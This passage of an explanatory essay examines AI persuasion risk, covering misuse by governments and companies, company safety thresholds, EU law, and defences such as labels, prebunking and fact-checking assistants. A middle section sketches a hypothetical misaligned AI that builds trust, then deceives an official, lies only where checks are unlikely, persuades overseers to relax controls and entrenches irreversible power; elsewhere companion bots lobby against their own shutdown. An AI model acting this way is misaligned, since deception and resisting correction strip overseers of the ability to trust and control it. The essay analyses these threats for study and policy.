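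Burtell and Woodside also expected AI to shift persuasive power towards whoever had the most money, data and AI expertise. A ban on commercial use of persuasive AI might leave it to states and criminals. They emphasised messages tailored to each person, but this part of their argument now looks weaker, since personalisation added only 0.4 points in the largest experiment. Their point about speed has held up better. Ideas used to spread from person to person, but a widely used AI could argue for the same idea with millions of people on the same day.

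In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". His post, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces, added that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". In 2025 sceptics could still reply that no existing model was superhuman at persuasion, but by June 2026 Clark could report that AI was decisively better than expert humans, at least in text. Whether this happened "well before" superhuman general intelligence depends on the definition of general intelligence, which Altman did not give.

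### A persuader in the hands of a state, company or group

Suppose a government wants its citizens to accept a policy that most of them oppose. With persuasive AI, it might proceed like this:

1. It trains a model, adapts an openly available one, or orders the companies that run popular assistants to cooperate.
2. It puts the model where people already spend their time, such as in a search engine, a school tutor or a companion app.
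3. It removes or buries the opposing arguments.
4. It measures opinion, adjusts the model's arguments and repeats them before the effect fades.

The first step, getting a model to attempt harmful persuasion, is already fairly easy. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* introduced a test of whether models will make such attempts, regardless of whether they would succeed. When researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to persuade a user to join the terrorist group ISIS, it produced both sympathetic and coercive arguments. This shows that a leading commercial model's safeguards could fail, but not that anyone would have joined.

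Most recorded campaigns have struggled with the second step, getting people's attention, but a state that controls popular apps already has it. The third step, shutting out opposing messages, distinguishes an authoritarian government from a political party and probably matters more than the quality of the AI. In 1948, Lazarsfeld and Merton named monopoly as a condition for effective propaganda. Barnes mentions two Chinese chatbots, XiaoBing and BabyQ, whose operators took them down in 2017 and changed them to stop them criticising the Communist Party.

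Repeated persuasion, such as weekly nudges from an assistant, might build up a moderate effect. If a monthly conversation moved someone by 10 points and 40 per cent of the effect remained after each month, the total would level off at 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. This would turn many doubters into supporters but leave firm opponents opposed. In practice, people might get bored or notice what the conversations were for. In Barnes's optimistic scenario, a government creates an AI celebrity who praises the ruling party, and people laugh at it.

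An attacker who targeted a smaller group, such as ministers and their staff, could put more effort into each person. Officials have also begun to use AI systems for their work. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that xAI's Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. Someone who secretly controlled such a system could influence which facts an official saw, and in what order, without having to win an argument with them.

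The supplier can do this without breaking in, because it decides what its models will argue for. ChatGPT's answers to voting questions changed within about a week of the 2026 midterm elections, probably because OpenAI changed a setting. That change looks harmless, but a company could use the same power to fight regulation it doesn't want. Barnes imagined companion bots telling their users, "I'm afraid this new law will get me modified or shut down." A milder version has happened without any such plan. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users who were attached to the model objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

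Religious and political movements could also use persuasive AI on their own members. Barnes expected this to favour the movements that work hardest to recruit and keep followers. Parents who feared that a rival group's AI might manipulate their children would let them use only an AI that shared the family's views. Each group would do this to protect itself, but the groups would then find it harder to cooperate with each other or to learn that they were wrong. Barnes was cautious about these predictions, because earlier alarms about technology and public opinion had often been exaggerated, and social media had probably not increased polarisation much.

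### A misaligned AI that earns trust first

A misaligned AI might use persuasion without anyone telling it to. In the version people debated online in 2025 and 2026, the AI starts by being useful and needs no special eloquence. An official asks it to summarise reports and check budgets, and it does so better than her staff. When she ignores its advice about a bill, the results are expensive. After a year, she has good reason to follow its advice and little time to check it.

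The AI then begins to mislead the official on a few questions that matter to its aims, especially about AI itself. It might play down evidence that systems like it are unsafe, or make a cautious adviser look unreliable, much as Ravna imagines in *A Fire Upon the Deep*. She may look for a second opinion, but her colleagues' memos and letters from voters may have come through the same system. The AI might also try to persuade the people who oversee it to relax their controls. If enough people believe the AI is safe, they will give it more work and more authority, and the false belief will become harder to correct.

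The weak point in the official's reasoning is what she infers from the AI's record. By the rules of probability, the record should change her opinion as follows:

odds that it is deceptive, after the record = odds before × P(record if deceptive) / P(record if honest)

Both an honest AI and a deceptive one that wanted her trust would correctly answer the questions she can check. If both were equally likely to produce the record, the fraction equals 1 and the odds that the AI is honest do not change. A thousand good answers show that the AI is competent, but they are weak evidence that it will be honest when no one can check.

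To exploit this, the AI has to identify which answers people can check. Suppose it lies in one answer out of a hundred, and the official checks a random tenth of the answers against a source the AI does not control. Each answer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing a lie. Over 1,000 answers, the chance of catching at least one lie is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. An AI that lies less often, or only about things nobody could verify, would be much harder to catch.

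Sceptics point out that politicians have always relied on experts who exaggerate the importance of their own field, and that democracies have survived. This is a fair comparison for an AI that advises one minister. But human advisers have different biases and can correct one another, which would be harder if the same model advised most ministers, their opponents and the journalists who question them. Competing AI systems might also correct one another, unless they had similar flaws or cooperated.

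Some participants in the debate thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for this scenario, because the official defers to the AI for its competence. They have a point, and it affects which evidence is relevant. We can learn little about the influence of an adviser someone has relied on for a year from an experiment that measures how much a chatbot changes a stranger's opinion in 14 minutes.

Even a successful deceiver would have to keep people persuaded for as long as it depended on them to run power stations and build computers. This would be a problem because most of the AI's effect in the 2026 contest had faded months later. The deceiver could get around it by using its influence to bring about decisions that are hard to reverse, such as giving machines control of essential industries.

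Altman has described a version of this risk that involves no deception. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he worried that models might "accidentally take over the world". If much of humanity talks to one model, and the model learns from those conversations, it could gradually convince everyone of something that nobody chose. The host, economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he found people pretty hard to persuade, and Altman said he hoped that was right. Kalla's eight-week experiment, in which hidden persuasion had almost no effect, supports Cowen's view, but it was short and covered a narrow subject.

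### One person out of sixty, or all ten

Some people argue that slightly superhuman persuasion would be enough for a takeover or another disaster. That depends mostly on how many people the persuader needs. Suppose a fraudster wants any one of 60 employees to approve a payment, and each has a 5 per cent chance of agreeing. If *p* is the chance for each person, *n* is the number of people, and their decisions are independent, then:

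chance that at least one agrees = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here this is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95 per cent. Now suppose a plotter needs all ten members of a committee. Even if each has a 48 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance of getting all ten is pⁿ = 0.48¹⁰, or under 0.1 per cent. The 48 per cent is the share of opponents whom AI won over in the 2026 contest. It is a generous estimate, because those people gave up nothing by changing a survey answer.

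A somewhat better persuader changes these results less than one might expect:

| Whom the persuader needs | Chance with each person | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of 60 | 5% | 95% |
| Any one of 60 | 8% | 99% |
| Any one of 10 | 5% | 40% |
| Any one of 10 | 8% | 57% |
| All of 10 | 48% | 0.06% |
| All of 10 | 55% | 0.25% |
| All of 10 | 93% | 48% |

When persuading any one of 60 targets is enough, a mediocre persuader nearly always succeeds, so extra skill adds little. AI's advantage is that it can make the attempts cheaply. When a whole committee must be persuaded, slightly superhuman persuasion still nearly always fails. A persuader would need to win over each member about 93 per cent of the time to have an even chance, which is close to the success rate required for irresistible persuasion. Vaz wanted to control nearly everyone, so he needed something as extreme as a virus.

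The claim is therefore true where one person can do the damage alone, but mostly false where many people must agree. If two employees had to approve each payment and the fraudster could try 60 separate pairs, the chance of success would fall from 95 per cent to 14 per cent.

Elections fall between the two cases. If half of all voters used an assistant that moved one user in a hundred from one candidate to the other, half a per cent of voters would switch, and the margin would change by one percentage point. This would decide only very close elections, but the assistant would not have to be especially persuasive.

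The calculations treat each person's response as independent of the others', which is rarely accurate. Suppose the fraudster's story has a 10 per cent chance of being good enough to fool half of the people who hear it, and a 90 per cent chance of fooling nobody. Each employee still has a 5 per cent chance of agreeing on average, but the chance of fooling at least one of the 60 is only about 10 per cent, because repeating a bad story to more people doesn't help.

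A persuader who needs all ten committee members does better if their responses are correlated. Suppose an argument has a 60 per cent chance of being strong, in which case each member has an 80 per cent chance of accepting it, and a 40 per cent chance of persuading nobody. Each member's overall chance of being persuaded is still 48 per cent, but the chance of winning all ten is 0.6 × 0.8¹⁰, or 6.4 per cent, about a hundred times higher than if their responses were independent. Members also talk to each other, so one who is convinced may persuade the others, or a sceptic may warn them.

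If three of the 60 employees would believe almost anything and the other 57 would never agree, the average success rate is again 5 per cent, but a fraudster who tries everyone is certain to succeed. An experiment's average effect would not reveal such differences between people.

**Detection.** A failed attempt can also end the whole campaign. Suppose the fraudster approaches employees one at a time, and one in ten of those who refuse reports him. His chance of succeeding before anyone reports him is then roughly

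0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.34

or 34 per cent instead of 95. If only one in a hundred reported him, it would be about 82 per cent. An AI could approach all 60 at once, before a warning could spread, though a burst of 60 similar messages is also easier to notice.

### Whether superhuman persuasion has a ceiling

The sceptics' best argument is that persuasion may be like noughts and crosses, where a player soon gets as good as anyone can be. If skill at persuasion could grow without limit, we would expect a few people to be spectacularly good at it, as a few are at chess, but the apparent examples are weak evidence. Famous politicians usually rose to power only once or twice, in circumstances that suited them, and nobody knows how they would have done elsewhere. Good salespeople owe much of their success to finding the right customers and making many attempts. Hypnosis works best on people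 who want it to work.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, replied to such doubts in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025). He wrote that human charisma seems to follow a bell curve, with Bill Clinton far out at one end, as Usain Bolt is for running. If running speed had a hard limit of 15 miles per hour, many good runners would be bunched at that speed. Bolt stands out, which suggests that the human record depends on how many people there are rather than on a law of physics. Alexander argued that it would be an odd coincidence if the limit of persuasion lay exactly at Clinton's level.

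This is a good reason to doubt that the best humans have reached the limit, but it doesn't show how far above them the limit is. Nobody has measured charisma well enough to draw its curve, and some of what looks like exceptional talent in a politician is luck. Persuasion also differs from running because it depends on someone else's mind, which can resist, and because even a perfect argument can't do better than convince everybody.

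Alexander also argues that an AI could combine the skills of the best human persuaders. He mentions Clinton's charm, Otto von Bismarck's statecraft, Steve Jobs's ability to inspire and Taylor Swift's popularity. Some people who were unmoved by Jobs would have believed a favourite writer. Others in the debate similarly argue that nearly everyone is susceptible to somebody, so an AI that could play every part would succeed with most people.

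How much an AI gains from mastering many styles of persuasion depends on whether different styles work on different people. Suppose each of ten styles persuades 10 per cent of listeners. If the groups overlap only by chance, an AI with all ten could persuade 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If the same 10 per cent fall for every style, it could persuade only them. The AI would also need to know which style to use on whom, or be able to try several without losing the listener's trust. The research on persuasion profiles found that people respond differently to different tactics, but attempts to exploit this have so far produced small gains.

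In the 2026 contest, AI beat elite debaters, so they had not reached the upper limit of persuasiveness. But its lead disappeared when it was held to human speed, so there is little sign that it has discovered better techniques. If its advantage comes from making more claims, that advantage may also have a limit, because people can read only so fast.

Evolution gives another reason to doubt that people are easy to manipulate. Our ancestors gained from manipulating others and lost when others manipulated them, so Barnes concluded that a stranger should not be able to change someone's behavior in important ways through a short conversation. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued more fully in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are quite good at deciding whom to trust and that most mass persuasion fails. The disappointing results of MKULTRA and of campaign leaflets fit this view.

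But these defences developed against other humans. A long, careful reply from a person is a sign of effort, and it may be reasonable to trust that person a little more for it. A chatbot can write such a reply to anyone in seconds. Evolution also did not make people immune to cult leaders and confidence tricksters, who often spend months gaining someone's trust. Barnes's argument is about short conversations with untrusted strangers, so she was more worried about AI companions and assistants.

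A related objection is that developers cannot easily train an AI to persuade people in lasting ways. They can ask someone's opinion right after a conversation, but finding out whether the change lasted or affected the person's behavior takes months. Training on the immediate answers could produce a model that is very good at getting people to agree, but only briefly. This is a difficulty for researchers, but a smaller one for a company that talks to the same users every week and can see what they later ask, buy and believe.

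**Rivals** will also answer back. Olejnik, who writes about technology and security, expects that everyone involved in elections will soon use AI persuasion and have equal access to it. Opposing campaigns might then cancel each other out, as they may have done in Erie County in 1940. In an informal test in 2025, one writer invited users of a prediction website to argue over how the writer should settle a bet. When one side pushed harder, the other did too. The writer gave in after users had promised about $4,000 to charity, which suggests that money helped where arguments had failed.

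Equal access to persuasive AI protects people only if they hear both sides. An AI that filters someone's news can leave out opposing arguments, and a government can ban the opposing side. Even when people hear both sides, the better-funded one may have better models and more data, and the true side may not win, since false claims have persuaded people about as well as true ones. Some social pressure also grows instead of provoking resistance. For example, if one person at a party urges a friend to drink, others may join in.

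Historical dictators are the hardest cases for the idea that society always resists. Lenin and Napoleon both took control of large countries, but sceptics answer that war and revolution gave them an opportunity they could not have created. An AI might support many ambitious people and wait for one to get such an opportunity. It would still have to avoid discovery for years and depend on an ally who might stop listening once in power.

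Part of the dispute is about what counts as persuasion. Some people who believe in superhuman persuasion include bribery, blackmail and drugs, while many sceptics have only conversation in mind. A machine with enough money could bribe people, but so can anyone else with money, and blackmail is coercion rather than persuasion. Others disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do in future, which *the three ai pills* describes as the usual source of sincere disagreements about AI. People who expect AI to surpass humans at nearly everything find it strange to make an exception for persuasion, while those who think the listener sets the limit don't expect a smarter speaker to overcome it.

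## Company thresholds, laws and defences against AI manipulation

People who disagree about how persuasive AI can become can still decide in advance what to do if it becomes highly persuasive. Since 2023, some AI companies have tried to do this by setting thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company promises to add safeguards or hold a model back.

### OpenAI's four levels of persuasion

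OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) treated persuasion as one of four kinds of catastrophic risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act on their own. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes people a lot of work, and that a model could produce any persuasion up to its own level with almost no human effort. It therefore defined each level of persuasion risk by the human persuasion that a model could match.

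| Level | How persuasive the model is |
|---|---|
| Low | As persuasive as a low-quality article |
| Medium | As persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with a random person |
| High | As persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest |

OpenAI promised to release a model only if it rated medium or below with its safeguards in place, and to stop developing any model that still rated critical with them.

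The critical level comes close to YGBM because it requires a model that can persuade "almost anyone" to act on a belief that goes against their interests. It does not require the effect to last, or specify whether the target has agreed to listen. OpenAI wrote that such a model would be a powerful weapon for "controlling nation-states", though it also called its thresholds speculative.

OpenAI's medium and high levels are far apart. A model that out-persuades champion debaters is clearly above medium, but nobody can say whether it matches a "country-wide change agent", a term OpenAI did not define. People who change a whole country usually take many years and have an organisation behind them, so a short experiment can't measure their persuasiveness.

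### How OpenAI tested its models

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety report for a model that reasons at length before it answers, describes four tests. The first used posts from r/ChangeMyView, the forum where the Zurich researchers later ran their secret experiment. Models replied to old posts, and human evaluators rated these replies and persuasive human ones from 1 to 5. A randomly chosen o1 reply beat a randomly chosen human reply roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the time. OpenAI would have counted anything above 95 per cent as clearly superhuman.

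The evaluators judged how persuasive a reply looked, and nobody measured whether it changed an opinion. The score also reflects only how often the model wins, not by how much. A model whose replies were all slightly better than the best human reply would score 100 per cent but could still fail to persuade most people.

In the second test, people chose the more persuasive of two short political messages. They chose o1's message over GPT-4o's 47.1 per cent of the time, so the newer model was no more persuasive. OpenAI used a version of o1 without safeguards because the finished version refused to write the messages.

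The other two tests used GPT-4o as the target rather than a person. In MakeMePay, a model played a con artist and tried to get money from GPT-4o, which had supposedly just received $100. The finished version of o1 got a payment in 27 per cent of 1,000 conversations, but only 4 per cent of the total money. In MakeMeSay, a model had to get GPT-4o to say a codeword, such as "crate", without GPT-4o working out what the word was.

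Scores rose quickly on both. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (February 2025) reports that GPT-4.5 got a payment 57 per cent of the time and won the codeword game 72 per cent of the time. It had started asking for just two or three dollars. But GPT-4o had no real money to lose, and companies train their models to be helpful, so its payments are weak evidence of how people would respond.

OpenAI rated both o1 and GPT-4.5 as medium risk for persuasion. In the GPT-4.5 report, it wrote that it was reconsidering its tests because none of them covered repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which the influence operations it had caught often used.

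### Why OpenAI dropped the category

Two months later OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework altogether. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a risk had to meet five criteria before the company would track it:

1. **Plausible.** There is an identifiable way for AI to cause the harm.
2. **Measurable.** Tests can track how close a model is to causing it.
3. **Severe.** It could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
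4. **New.** Nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or nobody can repair it.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria, but did not say which ones it failed. The second and fifth seem the most likely, since the existing tests were poor and a society misled by propaganda can in principle recover. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions.

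OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what replaced the category: the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave; limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations of misuse. The framework still covers a small part of the old category. OpenAI studies whether models can carry out long tasks, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, including tricking people if the attack requires it.

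The change divided experts. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, who objected that persuasion could be extremely dangerous to children or to people under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even on OpenAI's list of risks to research.

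An anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the decision, telling Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to test before release and much less clear-cut than helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's tests support the first point. But better tests were possible, and the UK AI Security Institute and Google soon ran experiments on thousands of people.

Usage rules can restrain a campaign that buys access to ChatGPT, but only if OpenAI notices what the campaign is doing. They do nothing about a misaligned model that persuades people for its own purposes, though a test before release might warn of one. A little over a year after OpenAI dropped the category, AI beat every group of human experts in the 2026 contest.

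### Google's harmful manipulation threshold

Google moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added "harmful manipulation" to the risks covered by its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm on a large scale. This is a lower standard than OpenAI's critical level, because the model doesn't have to be able to influence almost everyone.

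Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) still called the threshold exploratory. It recommended only moderately strict security against theft for a model that reached the threshold, on the grounds that the harm would develop fairly slowly and society could defend itself. The second reason depends on how good society's defences are.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google tests for this. The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, on how to divide money between two investment funds, or on which of two food supplements was better. Then they either chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side, or read cards that favoured one side.

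In some conversations, the model had a secret goal and was told to use manipulative techniques such as guilt, fear or false urgency. In others, it had the same goal but was told not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, people could sign a petition, ask to see an adviser, or give up part of their bonus to donate, invest or try the supplement. The funds, supplements and charities were fictional, which the researchers explained at the end.

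Both versions of the model changed more opinions on policy and finance than the cards did. The results on health were mixed, and the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening views people already held. The model got more people to invest their bonus, but it did not get more people to donate it or spend it on supplements.

In the policy conversations, software found manipulative techniques in 30.3 per cent of the replies from the version of the model told to use them and 8.8 per cent of the replies from the other version. The first version was no more persuasive on policy, although it strengthened more people's views on finance. Crude manipulation may therefore add little to what a model achieves with ordinary argument, at least in politics. The result also means a company can't judge how dangerous a model is by counting its manipulative phrases.

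Participants in India responded differently from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Most large experiments on AI persuasion have used British or American participants, so their results may not hold elsewhere.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded that the model was more manipulative than material made without AI, but not significantly more than earlier models. The model did not reach the alert threshold, an early warning that Google sets below the main one. This is mildly reassuring, but the non-AI material was a set of cards, which is a weak baseline, and the comparison can't show whether a model is more manipulative than skilled people. For ethical reasons, the researchers could not cause serious harm, so Google has to judge how a test with a few pounds at stake relates to harm on a national scale.

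### Where the three companies stand

By late 2026, Google appeared to be the only one of the three leading American companies with a formal threshold for manipulation. OpenAI had handled the risk through usage rules and monitoring since April 2025. Anthropic wrote in its 2024 safety policy that it recognised the risks of highly persuasive models but did not understand the ability well enough to make commitments. It has relied more on training. Under the constitution it published in January 2026, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses.

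A threshold for a model's persuasive ability does not determine whether the model will attempt harmful persuasion when asked. The earlier test of such attempts found that GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models nearly always tried to persuade users of conspiracy theories on request. A follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that newer GPT and Claude models had improved, while Gemini had become easier to misuse, even though Google was the company with the formal threshold.

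### The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

The main law on the subject is the EU's AI Act. Article 5 has banned some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025, but only when several conditions hold together:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Its aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
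3. The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators don't have to prove that anyone intended the distortion, because showing the effect is enough.

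The fourth condition, significant harm, excludes a lot of manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the law defines manipulation mainly by its results, while they regard it as a harm in itself because it undermines a person's ability to reason. If an AI system had designed Vaz's nougat advertisement, it would probably meet the first three conditions but not the fourth, because buying a box of sweets is not significant harm. A romance-scam chatbot that took someone's savings would meet all four, although fraud was already illegal.

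Political persuasion is the hardest case for the EU AI Act. A chatbot that wins over voters with a long list of accurate claims probably doesn't breach Article 5, since the European Commission's guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. If a tenth of the claims were false, a regulator might call the technique deceptive, but would still have to show that the voters would otherwise have decided differently and that significant harm was likely. An experiment can estimate how many people a chatbot influenced, but not which ones. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not stop a European equivalent of Vaz's department.

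No regulator seems to have announced a fine under the manipulation ban yet. The closest case is probably Italy's €5 million fine in 2025 against the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, but that was for breaking privacy law.

### Manipulation in the EU code of practice

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the Act. Goldman and Kahn report that some members of the European Parliament worried in April 2025 that the latest draft had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy optional. The stricter final version, published that July, says developers of the most powerful models must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template that the evaluation group based mainly on the code,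 covers the same four.

The code's definition includes distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. It therefore covers a national propaganda campaign and an AI that misleads one minister. It does not require proof that anyone has already been harmed.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. By signing, OpenAI agreed to assess manipulation, three months after it had dropped persuasion from its own framework. But the code lets each company set its own level of acceptable risk, so a company can comply with a fairly undemanding threshold. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, and it has not yet fined any over manipulation.

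### Labels on AI-written messages

The AI Act also requires chatbots to tell people that they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Such labels do not seem to make AI less persuasive. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. They told some that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no information. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to this effect, although nearly everyone believed the label they saw.

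This makes sense if people were judging the arguments, whose quality doesn't depend on who wrote them. A label might even backfire in a conversation, since Tomaino found that people argued back less when they believed their partner was an AI.

Labels would help most where the persuader's identity is part of the argument. If a label had identified the Reddit account that posed as a rape victim as a program, readers would have known its story was false. A label would not have helped Allan Brooks, who knew he was talking to ChatGPT.

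### Inoculation and prebunking

*Prebunking*, which grew out of McGuire's inoculation experiments, means warning people about a false claim or manipulative technique before they meet it. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues tested short videos that explained techniques such as scapegoating and false choices. When they ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, viewers became about 5 percentage points better at recognising the technique. That is a useful gain for a cheap advertisement, but the researchers measured it with a quiz soon after the video. Other researchers have found that such effects fade without reminders, and that some training also makes people more suspicious of true information.

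Another reason to doubt that this would work well against chatbots is that the videos teach people to spot emotional tricks, while AI seems to persuade mainly with large numbers of factual claims. Nobody can prepare viewers in advance for 37 separate claims. Knowing more about an issue gives only modest protection. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

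Prebunking is better suited to lies that officials can predict, such as a false election date or a caller who pretends to be from a bank and asks for a password. It could also help people who are about to face a known fraud, because they need to remember only one warning.

### Accuracy rules and limits on length and speed

A company or a law could require models to make only accurate claims. Such a rule made GPT-4o less persuasive when it promoted conspiracy theories, so the requirement would help against a persuader who needs people to believe something false.

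It would do much less in an ordinary political argument, where a campaign can easily find dozens of true facts that all favour one side.

Limits on the length and speed of AI messages would make both true and false claims less persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to the debaters' speed and message length, its effect fell from about 14 points to about 10. The limited AI still matched the coached debaters, and a campaign could run a million copies of it.

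Such a limit would make an assistant useless for most other work, so it is realistic only for narrow-purpose chatbots, such as those that answer campaign text messages. Neither rule would bind someone who runs an openly available model on their own computers.

### Proof that an account is human

Some researchers have proposed *personhood credentials*. A person would prove once, for example at a government office, that she is human, and receive a digital token that websites could check without learning her name. If each person could get only one token, nobody could easily run 100 fake political personas, as the service that Anthropic caught in 2025 did.

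No large experiment has tested whether this reduces persuasion. It would probably work well against networks of fake accounts and less well against a real person who pastes in AI-written replies. The system would also exclude people who can't get a credential, and a government that issued the tokens might find a way to identify its critics.

A fraud victim usually needs to know which human he is dealing with. The Arup employee could have ended the video call and phoned his boss on a number he already had. A rule that two people must approve every large payment would also have helped, even if the caller had been completely convincing.

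### AI assistants that check claims

An assistant working for the user could check a persuader's claims as they appeared and point out omissions. The team's 2025 experiments showed that models already rate political claims much as professional fact-checkers do. An assistant that also presented the other side's arguments might help more, because in the 1953 experiment on Soviet atomic bombs, hearing the opposite case removed nearly all the effect of a one-sided talk.

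Ratings that are right on average can still mislead people. In 2024 Matthew DeVerna and colleagues gave people ChatGPT's fact checks of news headlines, which did not, on average, help them tell true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when ChatGPT was unsure about them. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but researchers have not yet shown in a large experiment that a fact-checking assistant protects people from a persuasive chatbot during a live conversation.

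This defence would help most against campaign chatbots and fraudsters, whose targets are free to ask for a second opinion. It could fail badly against a misaligned adviser, because the official in that scenario might ask the same model to check its own advice. She would need an assistant from a different developer, and even that would not be enough if both models shared the flaw.
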